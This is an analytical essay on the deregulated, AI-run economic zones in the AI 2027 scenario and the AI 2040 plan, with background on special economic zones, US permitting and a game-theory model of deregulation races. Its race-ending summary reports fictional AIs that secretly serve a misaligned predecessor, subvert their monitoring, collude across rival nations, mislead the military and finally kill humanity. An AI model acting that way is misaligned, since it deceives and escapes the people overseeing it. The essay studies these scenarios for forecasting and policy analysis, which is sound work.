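# The national-security case for deregulated, AI-run economic zones in AI scenario forecasts

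## Background: scenario forecasts, special economic zones and US permits

*AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), describes a near future in which the US and Chinese governments waive ordinary rules so that a superintelligent AI (one much better than the best humans at every cognitive task) can build industry quickly. In the scenario, military rivalry makes both countries want to arm faster, so in mid-2028 they set up special economic zones "where AI acts as central planner and red tape is waived".

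The argument for deregulation in those few lines is that a rival is racing and falling behind would be disastrous, that rules are what slows building, and that the rules therefore have to go. Each step could be wrong independently of the others. Much also depends on which rules a factory faces, and in the United States many of them are not federal.

### A forecast in the form of a story

A scenario forecast is a dated story of how events could unfold, written concretely enough to check and criticize. *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI*, a forum post from shortly before *AI 2027* appeared, distinguishes it from fiction by requiring that events obey probability and cause and effect, and that details be consistent with one another and with the current world. Planners also use "scenario" in a quite different sense. For the Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), British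 officials combined six uncertainties into five contrasting futures for departments to test their policies against, and chose not to estimate how likely each was.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* aims for "predictive accuracy", according to its foreword. Daniel Kokotajlo, who founded the project, is a former OpenAI researcher. In 2021 he wrote a shorter scenario of the years to 2026 that anticipated several later developments, including US controls on chip exports. His co-authors are Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of the RAND Forecasting Initiative; Thomas Larsen, who founded the Center for AI Policy; Romeo Dean, who was studying computer science at Harvard; and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it engaging. The group wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then scrapped it and started again. They drew on about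 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of governments and companies, and on comments from more than 100 people. Vice President JD Vance has read *AI 2027*, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

*AI 2027* includes the economic zones as part of a forecast. Its foreword describes the work as "not a recommendation or exhortation", and the authors add that they do not endorse many of the choices people make in either ending. In July 2026 the same group, the AI Futures Project, published a plan, *AI 2040*, which it labelled "a recommendation, not a prediction" and in which governments delay superintelligence until 2040. The military reason for waiving rules in *AI 2027* therefore reflects how the authors think governments might well reason, not how they think governments should.

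The year in the title has caused confusion too. On 22 November 2025 the group added a note to the foreword about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that outperforms top human experts at virtually all tasks. At publication, 2027 had been their mode, the single most likely year for AGI to arrive. Their medians, the dates by which they gave it even odds, were somewhat later. The two can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives 10% to arrival before 2027, 20% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 10% to 2029, and spreads the other 45% thinly over the following decades. The mode is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%. The group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives the April 2025 medians as 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland. Alexander suggested in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that readers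 think of AI 2027 as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one that runs faster than about four in five of the futures the team could imagine.

The group has scored its own dated predictions. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they raised to about 75% in July 2026. By November the gap had closed and perhaps reversed. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, compared the scenario with an estimate by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, of how much AI is now speeding up AI development at Anthropic. If METR is right, that speedup is five months ahead of the scenario. Lifland, Halstead and their colleagues all now expect AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow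 down.

These checks concern AI capability, though, and provide little evidence about whether anyone would set up the zones. The passage on the zones is set in 2028, and the AI Futures Project considers its forecast through 2026 much better grounded than anything later. A story also doesn't show how confident its writers are in a particular detail. The group's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* acknowledges that percentages fit awkwardly into a narrative, and warns that writing a scenario out in full can make it seem more likely than it is. The scenario gives no probability for the zones, so it seems reasonable to have less confidence in them than in the computing figures in the early chapters.

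### Special economic zones

A special economic zone (SEZ) is a bounded area where some of a country's ordinary rules or taxes do not apply. *Special Economic Zones*, a chapter of the World Investment Report 2019 by the United Nations trade and development body UNCTAD, uses three criteria: a clearly marked area, a regulatory regime distinct from the rest of the economy, and infrastructure support. An ordinary industrial park does not qualify because it has no distinct regulatory regime. UNCTAD counted nearly 5,400 zones in 2019 and gave a figure above 6,000 in a later address to the 12th World Free Zones Organization World Congress.

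Shenzhen, on the border with Hong Kong, is the most famous special economic zone. China established the city in March 1979, according to Shenzhen Government Online's *Shenzhen Basics* (2025). On 26 August 1980, the standing committee of the national legislature approved special economic zones there and in Zhuhai, Shantou and Xiamen, according to China Daily's *40 years on, Shenzhen still China's reform and opening-up paragon* (2020). The rules for the zones in Guangdong province invited foreign firms in, taxed company profits at 15% and let firms import production machinery duty-free.

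Shenzhen's output was 270 million yuan in 1980, according to Longgang Government Online's *Congratulations to the 45th Anniversary of the Founding of Shenzhen* (2025), and 3.873 trillion yuan (about $557 billion) in 2025, according to EyeShenzhen (2026). On average, it doubled about every three and a quarter years. The figures aren't adjusted for inflation, which accounts for some of the rise, and the zone covered only part of the city until 2010. Shenzhen is also an example people choose in hindsight because it succeeded. UNCTAD found many zones that attracted few investors, and some that stayed empty or half-built for decades after a law had created them.

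Governments mostly relax tax and customs rules in these zones. UNCTAD surveyed 127 zone laws from 115 countries. Of these laws, 98 offer tax incentives and 94 a special customs regime. Only 41 make dealings with officials easier, for instance through deadlines for approvals or a single office that handles all of them, and 32 give preferential use of land. Some governments also let foreigners own businesses in industries that are closed to them elsewhere in the country.

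General labor and environmental law normally still applies in special economic zones. Some governments add duties in exchange for the tax relief, such as training local staff or treating waste water. Practice has often been laxer than the law. UNCTAD reports that some zones have insecure employment, discouragement of unions, laws that give employers more freedom to set working hours, and officials who enforce health and safety rules weakly to avoid disturbing investors.

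Real zones typically differ from those in *AI 2027* in purpose and scope. Most exist for commercial reasons. Where the laws in UNCTAD's survey state objectives, these are chiefly investment, exports, jobs and industrial upgrading, and UNCTAD's categories do not include defense. "Red tape" in the story could mean customs forms, pollution limits or safety inspections, but a typical zone law affects only the customs forms.

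The United States already has a modest form of special economic zone, called a foreign-trade zone. A city, port authority or similar local body can apply to the federal Foreign-Trade Zones Board for a license to run one. Firms in the zone can hold and process imported goods without paying duty until the goods enter the domestic market. Zoning, environmental and labor laws apply there as they do elsewhere.

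### What a large US site needs before it can open

To build a large factory or data center in the US, a developer needs decisions from several levels of government and from an electric utility, so no single official can approve the project or easily exempt it.

A developer usually needs local zoning approval first. States hold the power to regulate land use and pass most of it down to cities and counties, which decide what an owner may build on a given plot. If the zoning does not allow heavy industry or a data center, the developer asks the council or county board to rezone the plot or grant a special permit. The board or council normally holds a public hearing, where neighbors can object, before it decides. Building permits come after zoning approval. Some rural counties have no zoning, which is one reason developers like them.

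State agencies issue most environmental permits, including many that federal law requires. Under the Clean Air Act, a site with large gas turbines or rows of backup diesel generators generally needs an air permit before construction starts. In most places, the state issues this permit under a program approved by the federal Environmental Protection Agency. Discharging wastewater requires another permit, and drawing water from a river or aquifer may require one too. California, New York and some other states have their own environmental review laws.

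The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), in force since 1970, requires federal agencies to study environmental effects before they act. It binds agencies, not private companies, so it affects a private project only when the project needs something from the federal government: land, a loan, or a permit, such as the Army Corps of Engineers permit for filling certain wetlands. A data center built on private farmland with private money may never need a NEPA review.

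Where NEPA applies, the amount of study required varies widely. If a project is likely to have significant effects, the agency writes an environmental impact statement. If the agency is unsure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out. In 2023 Congress set deadlines of two years for impact statements and one year for assessments. If the project falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that the agency has found to need no detailed study, the agency only checks for unusual circumstances. NEPA sets no pollution limits, and an agency that has properly studied a harm may still approve the project that causes it. Limits come from other laws, such as the Clean Air Act and the Endangered Species Act.

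A large data center also needs a grid connection. It can draw hundreds of megawatts, as much as a city, so the utility has to work out whether its lines, substations and power plants can handle the load. The developer often pays for upgrades. State utility commissions oversee the rates and, in many states, the routes of new transmission lines, while the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission regulates transmission between states. A government can waive the procedures that cause some of the delay, but it can't waive the time it takes to manufacture a transformer.

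Labor law, by contrast, mostly doesn't require employers to get a permit before work begins. The Fair Labor Standards Act sets a national minimum wage and requires overtime pay beyond 40 hours a week for most workers, but doesn't cap the hours an adult may work. The Occupational Safety and Health Act requires employers to meet safety standards, which federal or state inspectors enforce. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector workers who want to form a union, bargain collectively or strike. The Davis-Bacon Act requires employers to pay locally prevailing wages on federal construction contracts. Waiving these laws would change how much the work costs and how dangerous it is, but would not speed up approvals.

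### Waiving a rule and applying it faster

Politicians who promise to cut red tape can mean waivers or fast-tracking. A waiver exempts a project or place from a rule. Fast-tracking keeps the rule in force but shortens or simplifies the procedure for meeting it.

Speeding up a permit decision differs from waiving the rule behind it, because a waived rule no longer binds the project and nobody can enforce it. Suppose a data center needs an air permit for its gas turbines. If the state hires more reviewers and decides in three months instead of twelve, the turbines still have to meet the emission limits, and a neighbor can sue if they don't. If the government could exempt the site from the limits, the developer might save the same nine months, but the neighbor would have no violation to sue over.

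Some cases are close to the line between fast-tracking and waiver. A categorical exclusion counts as fast-tracking, since it is a procedure within NEPA and leaves every pollution limit in place. President Trump's July 2025 order on data-center permits relies partly on this tool. But an agency could write an exclusion broad enough to cover a gigawatt campus with its own power plant. Nobody would then carry out the study Congress intended, and under NEPA the result would be hard to distinguish from a waiver. Weak enforcement of the kind UNCTAD describes also blurs the line, because a safety rule can remain in force without a waiver while nobody inspects for compliance.

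## How the zones arise in AI 2027 and other scenarios

Governments create special economic zones in both endings of *AI 2027*. The endings split in October 2027, when a committee of company leaders and US officials decides whether OpenBrain, a fictional American AI company, should keep using an AI called Agent-4. OpenBrain's safety researchers suspect that Agent-4 is misaligned, meaning its goals differ from those its makers intended. In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and by mid-2030 AI has killed almost everyone. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and rebuilds more carefully, and humans stay in charge of the AIs.

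The AI Futures Project wrote the race ending of AI 2027 first, as the course of events that seemed most plausible. It then wrote the slowdown ending from the same branching point and reused a long passage on how fast a robot economy could grow, so the two endings are not independent forecasts. By this stage of the story, the group was also guessing at the strategy of AIs smarter than any human, which it compares to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. Still, it kept the zones in both endings while changing much else, which suggests it expects governments to want zones whether or not the AI is trustworthy.

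### A Chinese zone in 2026

The first zone in AI 2027 appears in mid-2026, before the story splits into two endings. China has about 12% of the world's AI computing power, and its leading company, the fictional DeepCent, is about six months behind OpenBrain. The government starts to nationalize AI research and creates a "Centralized Development Zone" at Tianwan, which AI 2027 describes as the largest nuclear power plant in the world. The zone contains a giant data center for DeepCent and secure offices and housing for researchers who will eventually move there. It receives more than 80% of China's new AI chips.

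Rivalry is the motive at Tianwan too, but AI 2027 doesn't mention any waived rules there. The site offers electricity, concentration and protection from spies and hackers. By early 2028 in the slowdown ending, American cyberattackers can't easily get at the data center, so they go after chip deliveries, the power supply and the few people who work there. A race can therefore give a government reasons to fence off a site but no reason to deregulate it.

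### The race ending

The committee first hears from OpenBrain's worried safety researchers. Less worried researchers and executives then point out that DeepCent is only two months behind, so slowing down would sacrifice America's lead. The committee accepts this argument over the safety objection and votes to keep using Agent-4. The same argument is later used to justify waiving industrial rules.

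Agent-4 then designs a successor, Agent-5, which secretly serves Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain. In November 2027, Agent-5 produces prototypes of what it could do with more autonomy. AI 2027 says it could improve power plants and data centers, develop profitable products, help the military win the arms race, and lobby the government to "smooth OpenBrain's path through the bureaucracy". Agent-5 offers to deal with the bureaucracy months before it tells anyone about new Chinese weapons, and OpenBrain grants it the autonomy.

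China is now three months behind, and its General Secretary offers "unprecedented concessions" in exchange for a treaty that would pause AI development. He understands that American AI could soon make it easy to overthrow his government, and Chinese researchers have frightened him with evidence that the AIs may be misaligned. Most of the American public supports negotiating, but OpenBrain's leaders ask the president why they should stop when they are winning, and he agrees with them. Earlier Chinese approaches about arms control had also failed. The zones therefore serve an arms race that the American government had a chance to end.

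By early 2028 DeepCent has DeepCent-2, a mildly superhuman AI that is also misaligned. It recognizes what Agent-5 is doing, and the two AIs agree to support each other's interests against the humans. Agent-5 then persuades the US military that China is using DeepCent's AIs to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles, missile interceptors and the means for a nuclear first strike, and promises weapons that can counter them. In Beijing, the Chinese AIs make the same argument about the United States.

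AI 2027 doesn't say whether the Chinese weapons exist when Agent-5 describes them, and it doesn't show anyone checking. By this point officials almost always accept Agent-5's recommendations, and Agent-5 has completely subverted the system that is supposed to monitor it. A year later both countries have swarms of lethal drones and new missiles, so the warning comes true even if it was false at first, at least partly because both governments acted on it.

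In mid-2028 the two governments create networks of zones for new factories and laboratories "to speed their military buildup". AI plans the zones centrally, and "red tape is waived". A footnote partly explains why the military would need so many factories. One of the suggested weapons is an undersea drone that finds and follows an enemy's nuclear submarines, and the AI Futures Project thinks the US might need a few thousand.

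In AI 2027, Wall Street invests trillions of dollars in the zones. People who have lost their jobs to AI move there for very high salaries and shares in the companies. Agent-5 instructs them through smartphones and augmented-reality glasses on every detail of factory construction, because its designs are generations ahead of anything they know.

Most of the zones' capacity goes to building more factories, and the rest goes to consumer goods and weapons. This could still serve a military purpose, since a country that expects a long arms race may do well to build factories before weapons. The AI Futures Project compares the buildup with the Second World War, when factories switched from cars to tanks and planes, and assumes that superintelligent managers could make a similar switch about five times as fast. But more factories would also help Agent-5, which is trying to gather power and resources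 for itself. An outsider would find it hard to tell which purpose a zone served.

In 2029 the governments make peace. Each replaces its AI with Consensus-1, a jointly designed AI that they believe will look after both countries but that actually serves the two misaligned AIs. Peace removes the military reason for the zones, but they stay open. By late 2029 robots and factories have overcrowded them, and new zones appear all around the world. The motive is now financial. Early investors have become trillionaires, so more zones are "not a hard sell", as the AI Futures Project puts it. AI 2027 doesn't repeat that red tape is waived in the new zones, but nothing suggests that they have stricter rules.

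By early 2030 the robot economy fills the old zones, the new zones and large parts of the ocean. Consensus-1 still needs permission to build where people live, but gets it easily because trillions of dollars are at stake and AI has captured governments and the media. AI 2027 notes that people would have resisted earlier, since the robot economy is growing too fast to avoid pollution. Nobody decides to abolish the zones, but their boundaries stop mattering once the factories can go anywhere. For about three months Consensus-1 builds around the remaining humans, then kills nearly all of them with biological weapons.

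### The slowdown ending

In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead by taking a more careful approach, and the US government uses emergency powers to help it catch up. In November 2027 the president invokes the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense. He uses it to shut down the most advanced AI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, whose share of the world's total rises from 20% to 50%. In a footnote, AI 2027 explains that this is legally and politically possible because the companies' leaders cooperate, don't sue and accept token payments. It gives no comparable explanation for the zones.

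China again wants a mutual slowdown and considers going to war if it can't get one. In December, diplomats discuss a pause, a joint research project and an international regulator, but end up doing nothing. Neither government wants to look as if it is giving in, and neither is convinced that inspectors and monitoring equipment could catch the other side cheating.

By February 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-3, an AI that is better than top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. When American leaders ask it how to proceed, it describes three strategies:

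- Hold American AI back. China would meanwhile deploy its own AI aggressively in its army and economy, and gain an overwhelming advantage.
- Race hard, until the US can defeat China militarily or destroy it from within. China might realize what was happening and start a war, possibly a nuclear one.
- Make a deal that gives each side most of what it wants and leaves more time to manage the arrival of advanced AI.

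According to a footnote, Safer-3 still sees some risk that humans could lose control of its successors and thinks it could reduce this risk with more room to proceed cautiously.

The president consults his advisers and the committee and decides to race. The AI Futures Project takes his slogan, "We win, they lose", from the investor Marc Andreessen. In China, DeepCent's AI makes similar arguments to the government. Both countries then announce zones for the "rapid buildup of a robot economy without the usual red tape".

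The slowdown ending is a clearer case of the security justification, the argument that rules must be waived because a rival state would otherwise gain a decisive military lead. In the race ending, a misaligned AI supplies the evidence of a threat. In the slowdown ending, an AI that OpenBrain's researchers have good reason to trust proposes a deal, and the president rejects it. The zones in *AI 2027* therefore don't depend on an AI inventing or exaggerating a danger.

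However, waiving rules isn't one of Safer-3's three strategies. AI 2027 goes from the decision to race to the announcement of the zones in a few lines, and never argues that permits or safety rules would otherwise hold up the factories. Almost immediately afterwards, it says that "the bottleneck is physical", because companies have to buy and assemble equipment, and produce and transport robots.

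Many of the factories also exist already. The AI Futures Project imagines OpenBrain buying some of America's car factories and converting them to make robots. If it bought 10% of the country's car factories, it could perhaps make 100,000 robots a month. By then OpenBrain is worth $10 trillion and has government backing, so it can easily afford them. A working car plant already has its zoning approval, its grid connection and most of its permits. A converted plant might need new permits if it used different chemicals or much more power, but waiving rules would help it less than it would help a new factory on empty land.

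AI 2027 says conversion could go so quickly because of the AI's management. The AI can be on a video call with each worker, saying which piece to install where, while it is also on the phone to every supplier. For comparison, AI 2027 cites a claim by Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, that Elon Musk built one of the world's largest data centers in about a tenth of the usual time. It takes this claim "with a massive grain of salt" and would otherwise forecast much faster growth.

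By May 2028, three months after the announcement, the zones are running. AIs watch every factory worker through cameras and tell them exactly how to install each piece of equipment. The new robots could take over some jobs, but there aren't enough of them, and "the Pentagon gets first priority". Most of the robots work in factories and on construction sites, and many of the others are drones and missiles. In June, factories around the world run day and night with shifts of newly recruited workers.

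All this happens in an election year in which most voters want AI development to stop and OpenBrain's net approval rating is around −20%. Yet AI 2027 describes no vote in Congress on the zones, no lawsuit and no local protest against a factory. The closest it comes to a dispute about authority is in September, when the opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AIs and the vice president replies that Congress would be too slow.

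In July the US and China agree on a treaty, largely negotiated by their AIs. Both countries will replace their AI chips with new ones that can run only an AI built to enforce the treaty. The arms buildup slows, but in October the exponential growth in robots and factories "has continued". The treaty deals with chips and AIs, and AI 2027 does not mention it closing any zones or restoring any rules. In both endings, the rivalry ends within about a year and a half of the zones' creation, while the industrial expansion continues.

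### What "red tape" means

AI 2027 does not name any permit or labor law in connection with the zones, in either ending. It also does not specify the zones' location or size, how long the waivers last, or which official grants them. This is a large gap in the US, because a president who waived every federal permit would still have to deal with county zoning boards.

AI 2027 uses "red tape" again as a metaphor. In the September 2027 section, it compares Agent-4 to a chief executive who follows regulations only as far as he must and fantasizes about a time when someone will "cut the red tape". It later calls the design of Agent-5, which will ignore OpenBrain's principles altogether, "the equivalent of deregulation". The red tape in this comparison includes the rules meant to keep the AI honest. AI 2027 therefore doesn't reserve the phrase for pointless paperwork, though the metaphor doesn't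 establish what it covers in the zones.

AI 2027 treats drug approval differently from the zones. In the race ending, new medicines move through the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in mid-2028 at a speed it calls unprecedented "but still excruciatingly slow". In the slowdown ending, superintelligent AIs work as FDA bureaucrats and speed up the process. Approval is faster in both endings but still required, so at least some ordinary rules survive the arrival of superintelligence, and the zones are exceptions. "Waived", the race ending's term, suggests that the rules no longer apply in the zones at all. "Without the usual red tape", the slowdown ending's phrase, could also mean that permits are still required but issued very quickly.

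US federal law generally lets employers film people at work, tell them exactly how to do a job and run long shifts through the night, so the cameras, constant instructions and nonstop factories in the zones would mostly be legal without suspending labor law. The workers in the race ending also come voluntarily, for exceptional pay. The zones are more likely to suspend workplace safety rules, because people would be installing unfamiliar machinery at great speed, but this is an inference from the scenes. Reading "red tape" as environmental permits is also an inference, although the remark about pollution in 2030 gives it slightly more support.

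*AI 2027* doesn't list the laws waived in its zones, which makes the zones harder to assess as a prediction, though such a list would probably have made the scenario worse to read. A government can suspend customs duties in a zone fairly easily, and thousands of such zones already exist. Suspending the Clean Air Act or a county's zoning code would take quite different legal powers, so the likelihood of the zones depends on which of these suspensions the scenario assumes.

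### Zones that follow a deal

Special economic zones also appear in *AI 2040*, the plan that the AI Futures Project recommends. The *AI 2040 Plan A thread* on the Effective Altruism Forum lists its authors as Larsen, Dean, Lifland and Kokotajlo from the *AI 2027* team, plus Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030, and the zones are part of that agreement.

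The agreement confines AI-enabled industry to the zones, where the countries monitor it much as they monitor one another's data centers. It also caps growth in the production of robots and computing power at fourfold a year. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review that quotes the plan at length, puts the American limits for 2032 at 80 million robots and the equivalent of 5 billion Nvidia H100s, a standard AI chip. Demand is so high that a permit to make one robot costs around $200,000.

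These zones are almost the reverse of those in *AI 2027*. They are the only places where companies may operate, and companies there must accept inspection and a production limit, whereas a zone normally frees companies from rules that apply outside it. Growth could still be fast. Fourfold growth in a year means doubling every six months, while the deregulated zones of *AI 2027* would take about a year to double their economy without outside trade. The two figures measure different things, but the comparison suggests that the group, whom Kokotajlo described to Semafor as "not exactly de-growthers", thinks close monitoring and very fast growth can go together.

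*The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040*, a forum post, quotes a passage in which the plan's world has three kinds of territory by 2036. Industrial zones contain things like a gigantic strip mine beside "a city-sized factory full of robots and empty of humans". Many people live in arcologies, large skyscraper complexes surrounded by nature. Historic and nature preserves cover the remaining 99% of the world. Local zoning still exists, but developers avoid it by building the arcologies near existing cities but far enough away that the regulations can't block them. One commenter on the post calls this a dangerous precedent, because planning law exists to protect public goods.

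The industrial zones are empty of people because robots do the work. Only 8% of Americans have paid jobs by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, another forum post about the plan. *The Industrial Explosion* describes a similar order of events. It comes from Forethought, a research organization whose work on the subject the *AI 2027* team recommends. AI starts by directing human workers, which requires better thinking but no better machines, and fully automated factories come later. Forethought expects regulation to affect how quickly the first phase happens. The zones in *AI 2027* open during that phase, so labor and safety rules would matter a great deal there. Those rules would hardly matter in a factory without people, where the rules still worth waiving would be those on land, pollution and power.

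Alexander, who wrote parts of *AI 2040* but isn't listed as a co-author, explains the reasons for the zones in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). Uncontrolled growth could start another arms race. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, and they began at the same size, the American one would be about nine times as large after ten years ((2.5/2)¹⁰), and the US could easily crush its rival. Monitoring should also stop people from turning new medical technology into biological weapons. Alexander adds that, as a bonus, nobody would have a 200-story factory in their backyard.

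Fear of a rival is still part of the reasoning in *AI 2040*, but there it supports more rules. Each government accepts restrictions because it can see that the other is bound by them too, whereas in *AI 2027* each removes restrictions because it expects the other to build without them. Whether rivalry is a reason for a zone to have fewer rules or more therefore depends on whether the countries can check on each other.

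It is unclear how likely governments are to choose the second path. Alexander describes the plan as a world in which America makes only good choices, while other countries behave as they naturally would. *Plan A by AI 2040* largely endorses the advice but expects the limit on robots to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate. A limit per person would reduce China's lead, and the US would object to a limit based on how many robots each country already had. The reviewer is also unsure about confining industry to particular places. *The Conservation Ethic in AI 2040* notes that one family in the story receives a huge sum for its land in a zone, and asks what would happen to owners who refuse to sell.

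### Deregulation without a zone

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, made a security case for deregulation ten months before *AI 2027* appeared. His essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) projected that by about 2030 the largest AI training cluster would need 100 gigawatts, more than a fifth of US electricity production. He thought that America had enough natural gas to power it, but that environmental review, utility regulation, slow approval of power lines and companies' own climate commitments stood in the way. He feared that companies unable to build at home would build in Middle Eastern autocracies, whose rulers might seize the chips or steal the models.

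Aschenbrenner therefore called for exemptions from NEPA, federal action on transmission permits and utility rules, and the use of federal powers to open up land and rights of way. These proposals are much more specific than "red tape". They are also more modest in some respects, since he wanted to speed up power plants and data centers run by people, years before any AI could plan a factory. He wanted the rules changed nationally, with no special zone.

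Aschenbrenner comes closest to *AI 2027* in his discussion of what follows superintelligence. He expects regulation and public resistance to slow the spread of automated factories, but adds that competition might force governments to remove these barriers for military production, and that industry would then grow explosively wherever they did. The zones in *AI 2027* are much like a dramatization of this idea. Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Aschenbrenner both take fast AI progress seriously and arrived at similar expectations, but both came from OpenAI and probably shared many assumptions to begin with.

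Scenarios written for government planning tend to cover other topics. The Government Office for Science rates its five British futures on AI capability, adoption, job displacement, security, international cooperation and how widely the technology is distributed. None of the measures concerns land, permits or construction. *Advanced AI possible futures*, by the European think tank CFG, includes a scenario in which AI disappoints business users and private funding for huge new training facilities dries up. Waiving rules would do little for construction in that future, because the obstacle is a lack of money.

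### Zones with and without a race

Rivalry leads to the 2028 zones in both endings of *AI 2027*. After the peace deal in the race ending, however, crowding and profit are enough to produce new zones all over the world. In *AI 2040*, the rivals create the zones together. The AI Futures Project evidently thinks AI-run industrial zones could arise without an arms race.

This weakens the security justification only a little. The zones of 2029 extend a system that the arms race had already created, and by then AI has largely captured the world's governments. Those in *AI 2040* restrict industry, so they are not an example of rules being unnecessary. Neither work shows a government starting to waive rules for AI-run factories while it faces no rival and still makes its own decisions.

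The table compares the zones in the two works. Its entry on how the *AI 2040* zones end relies on *Plan A by AI 2040*, which assumes that the limits on growth lift in 2040.

| Zone | Who creates it | Reason given | Rules waived | Who directs it | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027*, Tianwan, 2026 | Chinese government | Catching up with American AI | None mentioned | A group of Chinese AI companies led by DeepCent | No end described |
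| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2028 | US and Chinese governments | Faster military buildup | "Red tape"; no law named | Agent-5 in the US, Chinese AI in China | Survives the 2029 peace deal; factories spread beyond it in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, race ending, 2029 | Not specified | Overcrowding in older zones, and profit | Not specified | Consensus-1 | Factories spread into human areas in 2030 |
| *AI 2027*, slowdown ending, 2028 | US and Chinese governments | Rapid buildup of a robot economy, as part of a race | "The usual red tape"; no law named | American and Chinese AIs | No end described; factory growth continues after the July treaty |
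| *AI 2040*, 2030s | Countries in the US–China agreement | Preventing a new arms race and monitoring dangerous technology | None mentioned; the agreement adds inspection and production limits | Not specified; all parties monitor it | Growth limits presumably lift in 2040 |

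## Is there a race that requires waiving rules?

The case for waiving rules in *AI 2027* starts from the race premise, the claim that a rival is racing and that falling behind would be disastrous. It reaches a waiver in four steps:

1. A small lead in AI turns into a decisive military lead.
2. The rival will not stop.
3. Rules slow down only the country that keeps them.
4. The rules therefore have to go.

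The conclusion also needs an assumption that its supporters seldom state, which is that the lead is worth more than whatever the rules protect.

Small leads matter in the AI Futures Project's scenario because AIs do the research. In August 2027, American AIs multiply the pace of AI research by 25 and Chinese AIs by 10, and China is two months behind. At 25 times the usual pace, two months of research equals about four years of ordinary progress. According to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, many people in San Francisco and Washington hold a similar view. If automating AI research decides the race, the first country to do it wins, and the other country's robots and cheap models hardly matter.

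Graylin writes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that American strategy now rests on the belief that the first country to reach AGI wins a permanent advantage. On this view, the only rational policy is to go as fast as possible while denying China chips. Graylin agrees that the competition is real but thinks a strategy based on an incomplete picture of it could do more harm than the threat itself.

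### A game between two states

Two countries can both end up waiving rules even though each would prefer that neither did. Suppose countries A and B can each keep their rules or waive them. The payoffs below are illustrative, with A's listed first, and higher numbers are better.

| | B keeps its rules | B waives its rules |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps its rules | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A waives its rules | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

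If B keeps its rules, A gets 4 by waiving its own and 3 by keeping them. If B waives, A gets 2 by waiving and 1 by keeping. A therefore waives whatever B does, and B reasons the same way. Each ends up with 2, when each would have had 3 if both had kept their rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma. A promise to keep the rules doesn't solve it, because each state would gain by breaking the promise.

The table leaves out the danger of waiving rules. Let c be the expected loss from accidents or loss of control, which is the extra probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage it would do. Subtract c from the payoff of any state that waives. If B keeps its rules, A gets 4 − c by waiving its own and 3 by keeping them. If B waives, A gets 2 − c by waiving and 1 by keeping. A state that cares only about itself should therefore waive its rules if c is below 1 and keep them if c is above 1, whatever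 its rival does.

A small risk might be enough to get there. If losing control of AI would do a country 100 units of harm on this scale, one extra percentage point of risk makes c equal to 1. But only the risk that the waiver adds counts. Skipping a public hearing about a factory's noise adds almost nothing to the risk of losing control of an AI, while skipping the safety tests on the AI that runs the factory could add a lot, so a government could sensibly waive the hearing and keep the tests.

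The loss may also depend on what the rival does. An official might think that caution at home protects very little if the other country is going to lose control of its AI anyway. Suppose c is 1.5 when the rival keeps its rules but only 0.5 when the rival waives them. A state then does better to keep its rules if the rival keeps them (3 rather than 2.5) and to waive them if the rival waives them (1.5 rather than 1), so the two could settle on either keeping or waiving their rules. They would no longer be tempted to cheat, but each would need to know what the other was doing.

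The dispute over waivers is therefore partly about the size of c and partly about the payoffs. Waiving alone is worth less than 4 if the lead disappears quickly, and waiving gains little if the rules cause little delay.

### The case against trading regulation for security

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (first version August 2025), Peking University law professor Gilad Abiri disputes both the payoffs and the assumption that c is small. He uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country should give up oversight of AI now to secure a lead, and deal with the consequences later. He accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation serves it, leaving aside whether the race is real.

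The belief has had practical effects. In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation, which did not become law. Supporters warned that America would lose to China without it. OpenAI told the government that the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and that state AI rules could undermine national security. Abiri finds a milder version in China, whose 2023 rules on generative AI dropped a licensing requirement from the draft but kept security assessments and political controls on content.

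Abiri argues that giving up regulation makes sense only if three assumptions hold:

- Durable lead: a burst of speed produces an advantage that rivals can't quickly erase.
- Low drag: a country can remove the drag of regulation and gain a meaningful amount of speed.
- Net security benefit: getting there first adds more security than hasty, lightly governed deployment takes away.

Abiri cites the narrowing gap between American and Chinese models as evidence against a durable lead. On Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote on competing answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The US had about ten times as much AI computing power as China throughout, and in 2024 it attracted $109 billion in private AI investment, compared with China's $9.3 billion. Abiri thinks leads fade because costs fall quickly, developers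 release many models openly, and researchers take their know-how with them when they change jobs.

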